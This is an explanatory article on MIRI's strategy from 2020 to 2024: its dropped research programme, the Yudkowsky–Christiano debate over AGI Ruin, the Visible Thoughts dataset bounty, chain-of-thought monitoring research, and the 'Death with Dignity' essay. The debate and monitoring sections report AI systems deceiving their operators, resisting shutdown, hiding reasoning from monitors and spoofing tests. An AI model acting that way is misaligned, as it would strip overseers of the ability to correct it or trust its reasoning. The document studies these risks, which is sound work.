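# MIRI's strategy posts of 2021–2023 and "Death with Dignity"

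## Why did MIRI scale back its own research, and why did it expect other research to fail too?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Its work centres on the technical problem of alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. MIRI worries most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, co-founded the organisation and shaped much of its thinking. Nate Soares was its executive director in 2020. Malo Bourgon wrote its fundraising posts and took over as chief executive in the autumn of 2023.

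Bourgon sketched MIRI's history in its January 2024 strategy update. Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI more or less as quickly as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. After looking into it, he decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who cared about existential risk and about reasoning well. From 2013 its main work was agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme, which its leaders gave up on in December 2020.

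### The programme of 2017

Most modern AI systems are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. The procedure works very well, but it produces systems whose inner workings are hard to understand. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described a search for new foundations for optimisation that would apply as broadly as gradient descent while being transparent and alignable from the start. MIRI did not expect them to beat ordinary machine learning on speed or cost. It also looked for parts of thinking that a person could follow as thinking, without returning to the hand-written symbolic AI of earlier decades, and ran experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously put into software. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language that suits mathematical abstraction.

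MIRI judged its research by an unusual measure, "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly slipping into nonsense, as mathematicians could with infinity after Georg Cantor but not in 1700. It guessed that most outsiders would find the work of academic interest only. It also kept results private unless it had a reason to publish them, a policy it called "nondisclosed by default". The researchers were therefore best placed to judge their own progress, and in 2018 they were confident: "none of us expect this research to die soon".

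MIRI hired because it believed that this work, unlike its older mathematics, could turn the hours of good engineers into progress. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that its research team was about to reach 20 people and that it planned to add around ten more by the end of 2021. But progress had already been slower than Soares expected, and he was disappointed by how much of the time had gone into repairing his own frameworks. Still, he felt less confused each week than the week before, and he expected exciting results "reasonably soon".

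### The verdict of December 2020

A year later, Soares had changed his mind. In the update that MIRI (2020) published that December, he wrote that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not report a refutation or a failed experiment, and he was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's poor execution, the difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory.

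These explanations have different implications. If MIRI executed badly, a better team might succeed with the same idea. If the theory was flawed, nobody should try it again. If the domain is hard enough to explain the failure, other people's programmes are probably in trouble too. Soares did not choose between them, and outsiders could not tell which was right because the technical details were private.

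He gave a reason for stopping that holds whichever explanation is right. Alignment researchers face a deadline because they do not control when someone will build AGI. Research that is moving too slowly to finish by then is worth little even if it is sound, so it can count as having failed even if it would have worked given another half-century. The people doing it would do better to gamble on something with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. In a passage that MIRI reprinted the following year, Soares put the odds of AGI by 2070 at about 85 percent. He said it might take twenty years or only two, and he would not be shocked to learn that some group was already very close.

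The pandemic seems to have sped up the decision. Many of the researchers had spent 2020 living and working together in rural areas, and MIRI said this led to shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction. The biggest change was dropping the 2017 work.

Some of the programme's staff left. Others stayed to try to rescue it, since many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and others moved to different experiments. For the longer term, MIRI listed several options that were not mutually exclusive. It might host a range of research approaches, commit to one entirely new approach after a period of exploration, or reuse ideas from the 2017 work in another form in later plans. None of these became its main focus, and by January 2024 MIRI ranked policy and communications above all research.

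### What shrank, and whether money had anything to do with it

MIRI scaled back its 2017 programme but continued its work on agent foundations, which had run alongside it. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, although MIRI made no effort to expand it. The public work that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 also came from outside the failed programme. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of describing agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, models reasoning in cases where the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider.

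Lack of money does not explain the cut. In a short summary of the update, MIRI wrote, "Our funding situation is good". It had budgeted $6.8 million for 2020 and spent slightly more than $7.4 million, largely because of staff relocation and pandemic precautions. It forecast spending about the same in 2021, between $6 million and $7.5 million. Its listed income for 2020 was about $6.4 million, roughly $1 million less than it spent. Most of that income came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and MIRI (2020) had announced in May that the foundation was giving it $7,703,750 over two years, its largest grant to date. MIRI held no winter fundraiser because it preferred to make its case to donors once its plans were firmer.

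In May 2021 MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced a further $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.4 million from Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. The terms of the larger gift limited MIRI to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, with the remainder available in 2025. That allowance covered at least a third of a year's forecast spending, and Buterin's gift alone covered more than half. The donations came too late to influence the decision, but they show that MIRI could have paid for a large new programme in 2021 if its leaders had believed in one.

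### Why not join somebody else's programme?

By 2020 other groups were working on alignment, several of them with far more computing power than MIRI. But Soares wrote in the same update that MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen, and that whatever they tried next was unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere.

Yudkowsky gave the reasons, naming specific people, in an early September 2021 chat with a group of mostly anonymous invitees, which MIRI published in November. One of them asked how he would reassign the researchers in their circle if he were dictator. Yudkowsky began with "I don't know" and went on to talk about miracles and dying with dignity, themes he discussed at length the next spring. He was pessimistic mainly because of the technical problem. Even if a few careful projects reached AGI first and cooperated perfectly, he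 thought they would have only some months, or two years, before someone less careful caught up, and that nobody could align a sufficiently powerful system in that time.

On individual researchers he was blunt, though not uniformly hostile:

- Paul Christiano was one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas. They were all wrong, but with ten more like him "something might go right".
- Chris Olah, who works on reading the internals of neural networks, was on a path to something important and would get far too little done, far too late.
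- Stuart Armstrong had done good work formalising the shutdown problem, which is the difficulty of designing an AI that lets people switch it off.
- Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, had produced a useful notion in quantilization, where an agent picks at random among its better options instead of hunting for the single best one.

He called most of the rest "mostly fake or pointless or predictable" and blamed incentives. People choose projects they know will succeed and yield a publishable paper, he argued, and that rules out real research from the start. He expected more money to produce more of the same kind of work.

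One invitee told Yudkowsky that he undervalued small problems, since people solve big ones by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky answered that he valued incremental work over decades about as much as anyone, but did not think there were decades left. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed letting AI systems run only when they came with a mathematical proof of safe behaviour. Yudkowsky objected that the theorems people can prove about a neural network concern things like rounding errors in its arithmetic, not whether the system is trying to harm anyone. Omohundro replied that people can write down physical limits formally, such as a requirement that a robot stay on the premises. He also expected AI to move away from today's opaque networks before long, but Yudkowsky did not.

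The chat also shows what he would have wanted from an employer. He had some machine learning ideas to test, but they required a sizeable closed project, staffed by people he trusted, that would not publish its work. He saw Anthropic as a "package deal" and was unsure it had the time or the interest, though working with five chosen colleagues in a closed-off part of the company would have been a step in the right direction. He would have been very interested in a similar arrangement inside DeepMind. He had not ruled out Redwood Research, then a few months old, but it had not yet shown that it could build anything on the level of GPT-3. One participant thought all this sounded feasible, since money buys computing power and five trustworthy people should not be impossible to find, which is a fair reply, although trust and secrecy would still be hard to secure.

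Over the following months, MIRI ran and published the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a series of long chatroom debates left almost unedited to give a "relatively unfiltered snapshot" of the disagreements. The participants included Christiano, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Richard Ngo, who had since moved to OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. They argued about whether a powerful AI can avoid being a ruthless planner, how abruptly AI progress will come, and which concrete predictions would distinguish the two sides' views. MIRI announced the first logs in a newsletter that also announced a paid dataset project. The last logs came out at the end of February 2022, and MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) invited readers to put questions to the debaters. MIRI later judged that the debates had helped it explain its views, but they did not bring the two sides together, as the next exchange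 showed.

### "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 numbered reasons to expect that AGI built by current methods will kill everyone. He would have accepted any method with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible, and that people with a textbook from a century in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he claimed that nobody would discover the contents of that textbook in time.

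Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), which listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that this could happen abruptly, and that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer lc (2026) reviewed both men's posts in light of that spring's AI models and concluded that Christiano's views had held up better. Commenters disputed much of this.

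**The first critical try.** Scientists normally learn by failing and trying again. Yudkowsky argued that this won't work with an AI strong enough to kill everyone, because no one would survive the first serious failure. He thought experiments on weaker systems help only so far, since some problems appear only in strong ones. His main example is an AI that behaves well because it has worked out that good behaviour will fool its operators. Christiano agreed that the first critical try has to succeed, but not that earlier tries teach nothing. He argued that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study deception before it becomes lethal. He thought the problem was largely institutional, because companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment and so nothing forces them to solve it. On deception, lc sided with Yudkowsky, although Yudkowsky had allowed that researchers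 might deliberately provoke such problems early. Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagree about how much the early lessons carry over.

Developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to do harm, and its good behaviour has to last once it is strong enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, citing human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans only to reproduce, yet they invented contraception once they were clever enough. He expected abilities to carry over to new situations better than goals do, because experience corrects wrong predictions but not a wrong goal that happened to fit the training. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, since developers can shape training deliberately. If humans had been bred carefully and continuously for friendliness, he would expect them to stay friendly up to a level well beyond present human abilities. He also didn't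 think good behaviour would have to survive one great leap in ability, because developers keep training an AI as its intelligence rises.

lc agreed with him here: each generation of safety methods has to cover only the gap to the next model, and the sharp jump in capability that Yudkowsky expected had not come by April 2026. One commenter's answer deserves more weight than lc gave it. Danger may follow a threshold. An ordinary improvement from one version to the next could be the one that lets a system spoof its tests and tamper with the training of its successors. A run of small, safe steps is decent evidence against sudden jumps in ability, but it does not tell anyone where such a threshold lies.

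**The pivotal act.** Yudkowsky argued that building a weak, harmless AI does not help, because someone else will build a dangerous one months later. In his view, the first group to build a powerful AI therefore has to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he did not advocate this and offered it only as a measure of the power required. An AI capable of anything on that scale would need something other than weakness to keep it safe. Christiano called the whole notion misguided. He argued that aligned AI could lower the risk gradually, for instance by speeding up alignment research or demonstrating the danger convincingly, without any single decisive step. He expected that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research.

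Much depends on whether people can check the work. In the chat, Yudkowsky had argued that a superintelligence could write arguments that fool any human reader, so people would have to trust it before reading them. Christiano replied that in almost every field, checking a result is much easier than producing it. The 2026 discussion raised similar questions about real systems. lc pointed out that companies now train models on narrow tasks, that models improve mostly at what they practise, and that they can practise catching misbehaviour in other models. Habryka, a commenter, objected that models were good at software engineering, which speeds up AI development, and poor at the conceptual thinking that alignment requires. Someone else cited published cases of automated safety research and said they were stronger than any comparable capabilities work. The reply was that this is not the kind of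 work that would align a superintelligence. Habryka's objection is as much about where the training effort goes as about what is possible, and Christiano's prediction does not settle that.

**Failure as evidence.** Several of the 43 points rely on MIRI's own failed attempts. The clearest example is corrigibility, the property of letting people correct an AI or switch it off. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so a capable planner has a reason to resist shutdown. MIRI had looked for a coherent formula for an agent that accepts shutdown without trying to bring it about, and had not found one. Christiano thought this failure showed little, because society has spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. He concluded that nobody knows how hard alignment is, though it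 may well be very hard. The inference from MIRI's failure is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's case, and Soares had partly conceded this in 2020 when he named poor execution as a possible cause. The behaviour of later models provides only limited evidence. lc found that the AI agents of early 2026 accepted changed instructions without resistance, but a commenter answered that resistance should be expected only from more coherent systems.

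Christiano complained more generally that Yudkowsky claimed twenty years of support for his intuitions but would not state predictions that could test them. Yudkowsky had made at least one such prediction. When lc repeated the complaint in 2026, a commenter recalled a prediction market from September 2022 on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would understand any useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been new to the AI and cognitive science of 2006. Yudkowsky had bet the price of "yes" down to 25 percent.

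Both men's positions, or at least their emphasis, have since shifted. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He once put the chance of a fast takeoff, meaning anything else, at around 30 percent. According to a commenter on lc's post who had spoken to him a few days before, he now gives a slow takeoff only a 40 percent chance, which is a significant move towards Yudkowsky's view. The same commenter had the impression that Christiano had lost a bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

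*AGI Ruin* had dismissed the idea that humanity could just decide not to build AGI. lc thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had abandoned this position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A commenter disagreed, and the 2022 text supports the commenter, since it already allowed that a complete halt to hardware and software progress everywhere on Earth would remove the deadline. By January 2024, however, the two had given up hope that people as they are now would solve alignment. MIRI wrote that month that both thought humanity should stop attempting alignment at its present level of intelligence and first find ways to make people smarter.

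## What was the Visible Thoughts Project, and what came of it?

In November 2021, eleven months after giving up on its 2017 programme, MIRI offered up to $1.2 million for interactive fantasy stories annotated with what their writers were thinking as they wrote. Soares, who wrote the announcement, wanted to use the stories as training data to test whether a language model, a program trained to predict text, becomes easier to understand if it learns to write out its thoughts while producing its output. The project relied on ordinary machine learning, which the 2017 programme had tried to move away from.

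### The dungeon runs

The format came from AI Dungeon, a text role-playing game run by a language model acting as dungeon master. The player types an action, and the dungeon master replies with what happens next. MIRI wanted human-written "runs" of such a game that included the dungeon master's thoughts, which the system's operators would see but the players would not.

In MIRI's example, the player is a new student at a magical academy that is under attack by zombies. On the way to breakfast with a roommate, Lior, the student hears a shout and asks what it was. The dungeon master first writes out the thoughts behind the answer. The shout came from Morven, an aggressive Fire mage who has just found a zombie and will try to burn it. Lior knows Morven's voice but does not know about the zombie, so he will worry that Morven is about to set something on fire. The dungeon master then writes the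 text for the player, which leaves out the zombie. In it, Lior says the shout sounded like Morven and hopes the academy isn't about to burn.

Authors marked the different kinds of thought with punctuation:

- Plain text was for reasoning inside the fictional world, such as what Lior knows. MIRI called this "Watsonian", after the narrator of the Sherlock Holmes stories.
- Round brackets were for reasoning about the story as a story, such as the note that the shout is there to introduce the premise. MIRI called this "Doylist", after the author.
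- Square brackets were for facts to remember later, such as Morven being a Fire mage.
- Curly braces, which were optional, were for moments when the dungeon master notices that the story is stuck and backs up.

MIRI wanted thoughts that helped produce the text, not explanations added afterwards. Yudkowsky and a co-author took turns writing their sample run, so the person who wrote a thought never wrote the story text that followed from it. If a thought left out too much, the other writer noticed at once.

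### The training plan and the test

MIRI planned to retrain a large existing model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, to work in two modes. The first would predict the next thought, *t*, from the recent history of the run, *h*. The second would predict the story text, *s*, from the history and the thought. Training would minimise each mode's log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the human author wrote: −log p(*t* | *h*) for the first and −log p(*s* | *h*, *t*) for the second. The finished model would generate a thought and then use it to continue the story.

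Soares said that if the project succeeded, an untrained person could read the thoughts and predict where the story was about to go, and sometimes explain why something had happened. An operator who disliked the story could also edit the thoughts to change it in a controllable way. Editing is the stricter test, because a reader might still guess the plot from plausible thoughts that the model didn't use to write the story. If changing the thoughts reliably changes the story, the model must be using them. Neither test shows how the model arrives at its thoughts, and Soares accepted this. He called the project less ambitious than Olah's work on the internals of neural networks, which he thought deserved all the money it could productively use.

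Each step of a run would have about 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story, so a 1,000-step run would come to 300,000 words and 100 runs to 30 million. MIRI guessed that a skilled author would need two months to write a run, and that the whole set would take about 20 author-years. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs, or $20 a step, and then $1 million for 100 more, or $10 a step. Only Yudkowsky or people he chose would decide which runs were good enough. The full $1.2 million was between a sixth and a fifth of what MIRI had expected to spend in 2021.

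### Why fund an idea that Soares doubted?

Soares wrote that he had little hope for alignment plans that rely on an AI having thoughts people can read. But several other researchers' plans did, for instance by assuming that people could inspect an AI's thinking well enough to catch early signs of deception. He and Yudkowsky wanted evidence on whether modern AI could work this way at all. The models were best at writing English, and a dungeon master's thoughts seemed relatively easy for an introspective author to put into words. Soares admitted that supporters of those plans might not consider the experiment a fair test.

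He also hoped to find people who could carry out projects like this one, an ability he considered MIRI's bottleneck at the time. Yudkowsky had a handful of other ideas that seemed worth pursuing, but each needed a leader who could grasp the point and work without constant correction. The bounty doubled as a recruitment test. Anyone who could organise a pool of writers and produce 100 good runs would probably get a job offer. Soares said that being able to carry out such projects would also let MIRI take advantage of a miracle if one came.

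MIRI had first tried to build the dataset privately, in mid-2021. Soares thought that training on such thoughts might make models more capable, for example by keeping long stories consistent, and MIRI's policy was to try projects with that risk in-house first. MIRI went public because the work was going too slowly, other people were by then publishing similar ideas, and the likely capability gain looked modest.

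MIRI had therefore committed money and some senior staff time, but its strategy did not depend on the result. Soares said he did not expect small projects like this to save the world. The project was a reasonable bet, although a huge prize for whoever could scale up was a better way to find an executive than to buy text, so its two aims conflicted.

### Objections to the design

Many of the first commenters on LessWrong liked the idea but not the specification. A researcher from EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, offered to train MIRI's models for free but did not see why each run had to be so long. Language models of the time could process only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, which is about five of a run's thousand steps at 300 words a step. In her experience, many short examples also trained a model better than a few long ones of the same total length.

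Yudkowsky gave three reasons for wanting long stories. He expected authors to find a long story easier to write, per step, than a short one that had to reach a satisfying end. MIRI was also more worried about future systems with long attention spans than about the systems of 2021. Finally, players' main complaint about AI dungeons was that the stories became incoherent over time, and he wanted data that could help with that. If nobody could use the dataset yet, MIRI could leave it available as a challenge.

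The researcher still disagreed, arguing that it is much easier to find 1,000 people to write 60 pages each than 100 people to write 600, and that less is lost when someone drops out. She also thought that several years and a million dollars was too much for a pilot. Her argument was the stronger one, and Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying MIRI would be "ecstatic" to receive complete shorter runs and would pay for them proportionally.

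Other people worried about the pay. A writer could spend months on a run only to have it rejected, or find that ten others had finished first. One person compared the offer to a lottery. Another calculated that the later rate was about 3.3 cents a word, when most publications pay 6 to 10 cents. MIRI published an FAQ in December 2021 and later removed much of the risk for writers by paying $20 a step for good partial runs, up to at least the first 5,000 steps.

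Several commenters suggested cheaper sources of data, such as adding thoughts to existing books or hiring a company that produces training data to order. The objection to annotating books was that the annotations would record a reader's guesses about the author's reasons, not the thinking that produced the text. One person who had tried it also found it harder than writing from scratch.

The most serious doubt about the experiment was that a model might predict the thoughts and the story through unrelated mechanisms, in which case the thoughts would reveal nothing about how it wrote the story. Defenders of the design pointed out that the thoughts came first and fed into the story, and that editing them would show whether they mattered. This is a good answer, but it depends on running that test. A participant who had attempted a short run thought the examples MIRI was accepting mostly spelled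 out common sense that models lacked, and did not read like a dungeon master's real thoughts.

Soares himself had warned that the project might advance AI capabilities, and evidence soon supported his concern. Commenters linked to two papers, from December 2021 and January 2022, in which researchers got better answers from models by having them write out intermediate steps.

### What MIRI received

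In January 2022 MIRI accepted its first partial run, by a team led by the LessWrong user Vanilla_cabs. The run was 266 steps long when MIRI posted it as a model for others, and the team earned $5,320 for it.

By March 2023 MIRI had withdrawn the $20,000 prizes and was paying $10 a step for new runs, while runs it had approved before January 2023 kept the old rate. According to MIRI's guide for writers, applicants received $100 for a sample of six to eight steps with a sketch of the plot, and $50 for five more steps if the reviewers liked the first batch. The call for writers also appeared in *Open Thread 262* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with LessWrong readers. MIRI's own reviewers were now giving individual authors feedback on their steps, although MIRI had looked for an executive so that it wouldn't have to provide this kind of oversight.

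MIRI stopped recruiting writers on 12 October 2023 and announced the project's closure in its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024). The original announcement gives the closing date as 31 May 2024. The guide for writers gives it as 31 May 2023, which must be an error, since the same page dates the end of recruitment to October 2023.

MIRI wrote that it had hoped to get a new kind of dataset and to use the bounty to attract someone who could build an organisation to produce one, but that neither had happened. Meanwhile machine learning had moved on, and data that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. MIRI did not say how many runs it had accepted, and it reported no training experiment. The project never got as far as testing the 2021 hypothesis.

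### Readable reasoning came by another route

Models learned to write out their reasoning without MIRI's dataset. The January 2022 paper, from Google, showed that large models solve harder problems when a prompt leads them to write a "chain of thought", a series of short intermediate steps. Since late 2024, companies have released "reasoning models", which do this by default. Companies train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Because written reasoning helps, the models learn to produce a lot of it without people having to write 30 million words of thoughts by hand.

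Soares's guess about capabilities was right. Yudkowsky was also right when he said, while defending the long runs, that this sort of transparency would matter strategically only if it was useful enough for other developers to adopt it. They did, and their safety teams got readable reasoning as a by-product.

How far a model's written reasoning can be trusted is still disputed. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should monitor this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, although some will go unnoticed. They thought the opportunity to do so was partly luck, since many safety researchers had once expected opaque agents, and warned that it was fragile. They also thought the method might not work on a superintelligence, even one that still reasoned in English.

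Faithfulness and monitorability are separate questions, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) suggests. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Monitorability is whether someone watching the model can catch it doing something wrong. MIRI's editing test bears mainly on faithfulness, and its prediction test mainly on monitorability.

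The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported failures of the kind the commenters had feared. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests that such failures may occur because a model justifies an answer after the fact, uses the text to support computation that happens elsewhere, or hides information in it. No leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. But *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found that larger models follow their written steps more closely, the trend MIRI would have hoped for.

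Monitorability seems to be getting worse. In March 2026, OpenAI was reassured that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*). By November, it was less reassured. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they do write. OpenAI called its measures imperfect but expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested unreleased models and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

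Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable by accident. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide the thought but keep the behaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argued that such mistakes at Anthropic gave people somewhat less reason to trust what its models write in their reasoning, though the models affected were not yet very dangerous.

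Some of the loss may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) described an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. The aim is close to MIRI's in 2021, but the method needs no human-written thoughts.

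## What did "Death with Dignity" mean, and was it MIRI's strategy?

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted the essay *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong. He began by saying it was obvious that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Most of the rest of the essay is a dialogue with an imaginary questioner about what that means in practice.

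Yudkowsky used "Death with Dignity" to give people a reason to keep working when survival seemed very unlikely. When his questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, he answers, "Don't be ridiculous." If the chance of survival is so low that doubling it only takes it "from 0% to 0%", people who care about the outcome may see no point in working on it. He wanted them to judge their work by something they could still achieve. For instance, researchers who read the internals of neural networks might at best produce a vague warning that an AI was planning to deceive its makers, and the managers would find reasons to carry on. He thought humanity would still have died with more dignity than if nobody had tried to produce a warning.

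### Preparing for a miracle

Yudkowsky had already used the phrase in the September 2021 chat that MIRI published that November. Asked where he would send other researchers, he said he saw no way to win through hard work alone. They could hope for a "miracle", meaning a good surprise that broke his pessimistic model, and prepare for one by trying to die "with more dignity on the mainline", the future he expected. The reason was that people who are doing careful work when a surprise comes are better placed to use it.

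Another participant asked what this would look like. Yudkowsky suggested that national security officials might convince their foreign counterparts that stealing and running AGI code is as bad as a full nuclear launch. He also suggested that more AGI groups might stop publishing or agree not to race. He wasn't sure that anyone could do these things in real life, and he said none of them would save the world without technical progress. In a preface to the chat, he added that it is still better for the world to end a year later than immediately.

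In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky still connected dignity with miracles but played the connection down. He expected to be wrong about many things, but argued that such errors usually make outcomes worse, just as a mistake about rocketry usually makes a rocket explode sooner rather than fly better than planned. He told readers not to set their hearts on surviving.

### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky measured dignity by the log odds of humanity's survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds in base 2 are log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so doubling the odds adds one bit of dignity.

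| Chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% to 50% | 49.9 | 9.96 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 1.17 |

A move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is invisible on a chart of probabilities, but it adds one bit of log odds, the same as a move from 50 to 67 percent. About ten such gains would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.1 to 50 percent. Yudkowsky could therefore tell people that their work mattered even though it would probably not save anyone. He applied the same reasoning to his own effort. He had worked hardest, and partly burned out, when he thought the chance was around 50 percent and each bit added the most probability. Now he was taking some time partly off.

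The last two rows of the table come from a commenter who put the risk of doom at 20 percent and supposed that Yudkowsky put it at 99. A great research success might cut the commenter's risk to 10 percent and Yudkowsky's only to 98. The commenter's gain is ten times larger in percentage points, but the two gains are nearly equal in bits. Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark, where people who disagree about how many dials there are can still agree on how much finding the first digit helps.

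This agreement isn't guaranteed, because a research project's effect depends on how the world works. A technique that is safe only if AI improves gradually might add a full bit to the log odds on Christiano's view of the future and almost nothing on Yudkowsky's. Evidence is different, since by Bayes' rule it adds the same amount to the log odds of everyone who agrees on how strong it is.

Readers also could not tell whether Yudkowsky's "0%" meant one chance in a thousand or one in ten billion. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, said the number was obviously not literal and that he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's actual estimate were as low as one in a billion.

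The size of the chance matters because reasoning from probabilities becomes unreliable when they are small enough. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the rationalist community's Secular Solstice, Speyer pointed out that a minute chance of a wonderful future is just as suspect a reason to act. But he added that wearing a seatbelt is sensible even on a short car journey, where the risk of a serious crash is about one in a hundred million. One chance in a thousand of saving everyone is far larger than the chances at which the reasoning fails. Speyer quoted the post at length and said he did not know how seriously to take it.

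### What Yudkowsky wanted to prevent

In much of the dialogue, Yudkowsky warns against planning around comfortable but unlikely assumptions. Someone with a scheme that probably won't work reasons that, since everyone dies if it fails, they may as well act as if it will succeed. Yudkowsky replies that a person could reasonably do this only once. In practice, people do it each time they meet an unpleasant fact, and they don't keep count. If they make three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a one in a thousand chance of being real.

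He also thought that some surprise might make alignment easier, but that the particular surprise a given scheme needs is much less likely, and that people who have stopped looking at the real situation will find it harder to notice a different one. He wrote that a plan in an untested field that at first seems to have a 40 percent chance of working has no chance in real life. Even a plan that looked certain to him might work only half the time.

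The other danger was desperate people doing harm. The questioner proposed lying about how much hope there is, to keep everyone calm and raise money. Yudkowsky answered that if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they lose the ability to coordinate just when a real opportunity appears. He gave the example of robbing a bank to help the poor, which looks good only to someone who ignores most of the consequences, such as the loss of trust. He thought people who don't spontaneously think of those consequences should not reason by adding up outcomes at all, and should go by their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He added that if the world is going to end anyway, an unethical act would not save it.

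One commenter thought Yudkowsky had overstated the case against lying, since a person who mostly tells the truth still conveys information. That is correct as information theory, but it does not justify the scheme in the dialogue, where the lie is about what people would later need to coordinate on.

### Should anyone maximise log odds?

A commenter on the post pointed out that maximising expected log odds is incoherent. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5 percent chance of survival, while another is equally likely to give it a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance. The second plan is better, because its overall chance of survival is 0.55 percent. But its expected log odds are −8.30 bits, compared with −7.64 for the first, so someone maximising expected log odds would choose the first plan, which is more likely to end in extinction.

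The score also depends on when someone calculates it. Before the lottery is resolved, the chance of survival is 0.55 percent, which is higher than 0.5 percent in log odds as well. This violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, under which a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes. It also creates a reason to avoid learning, because finding out whether the true figure is 0.1 or 1 percent lowers the average log odds without changing the average probability. This happens because the log odds curve is concave at low probabilities. (The comment has "convex", a slip that does not affect the argument.) Above 50 percent the curve is convex, so the same rule would favour gambles.

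Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to betting. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet should not stake everything on a 51 percent chance of doubling their money. The bet is favourable on average, but someone who stakes everything ten times in a row has about one chance in 840 of avoiding bankruptcy. The gambler should instead stake a fraction each time, which amounts to playing for the logarithm of their wealth. Similarly, he argued, humanity should pursue gains in log odds as long as it expects more opportunities for such gains and no single opportunity to raise the probability by a large amount. Over the long term, he said, "you play for absolute probabilities." Dignity was the short-term substitute until the chances of survival were no longer tiny.

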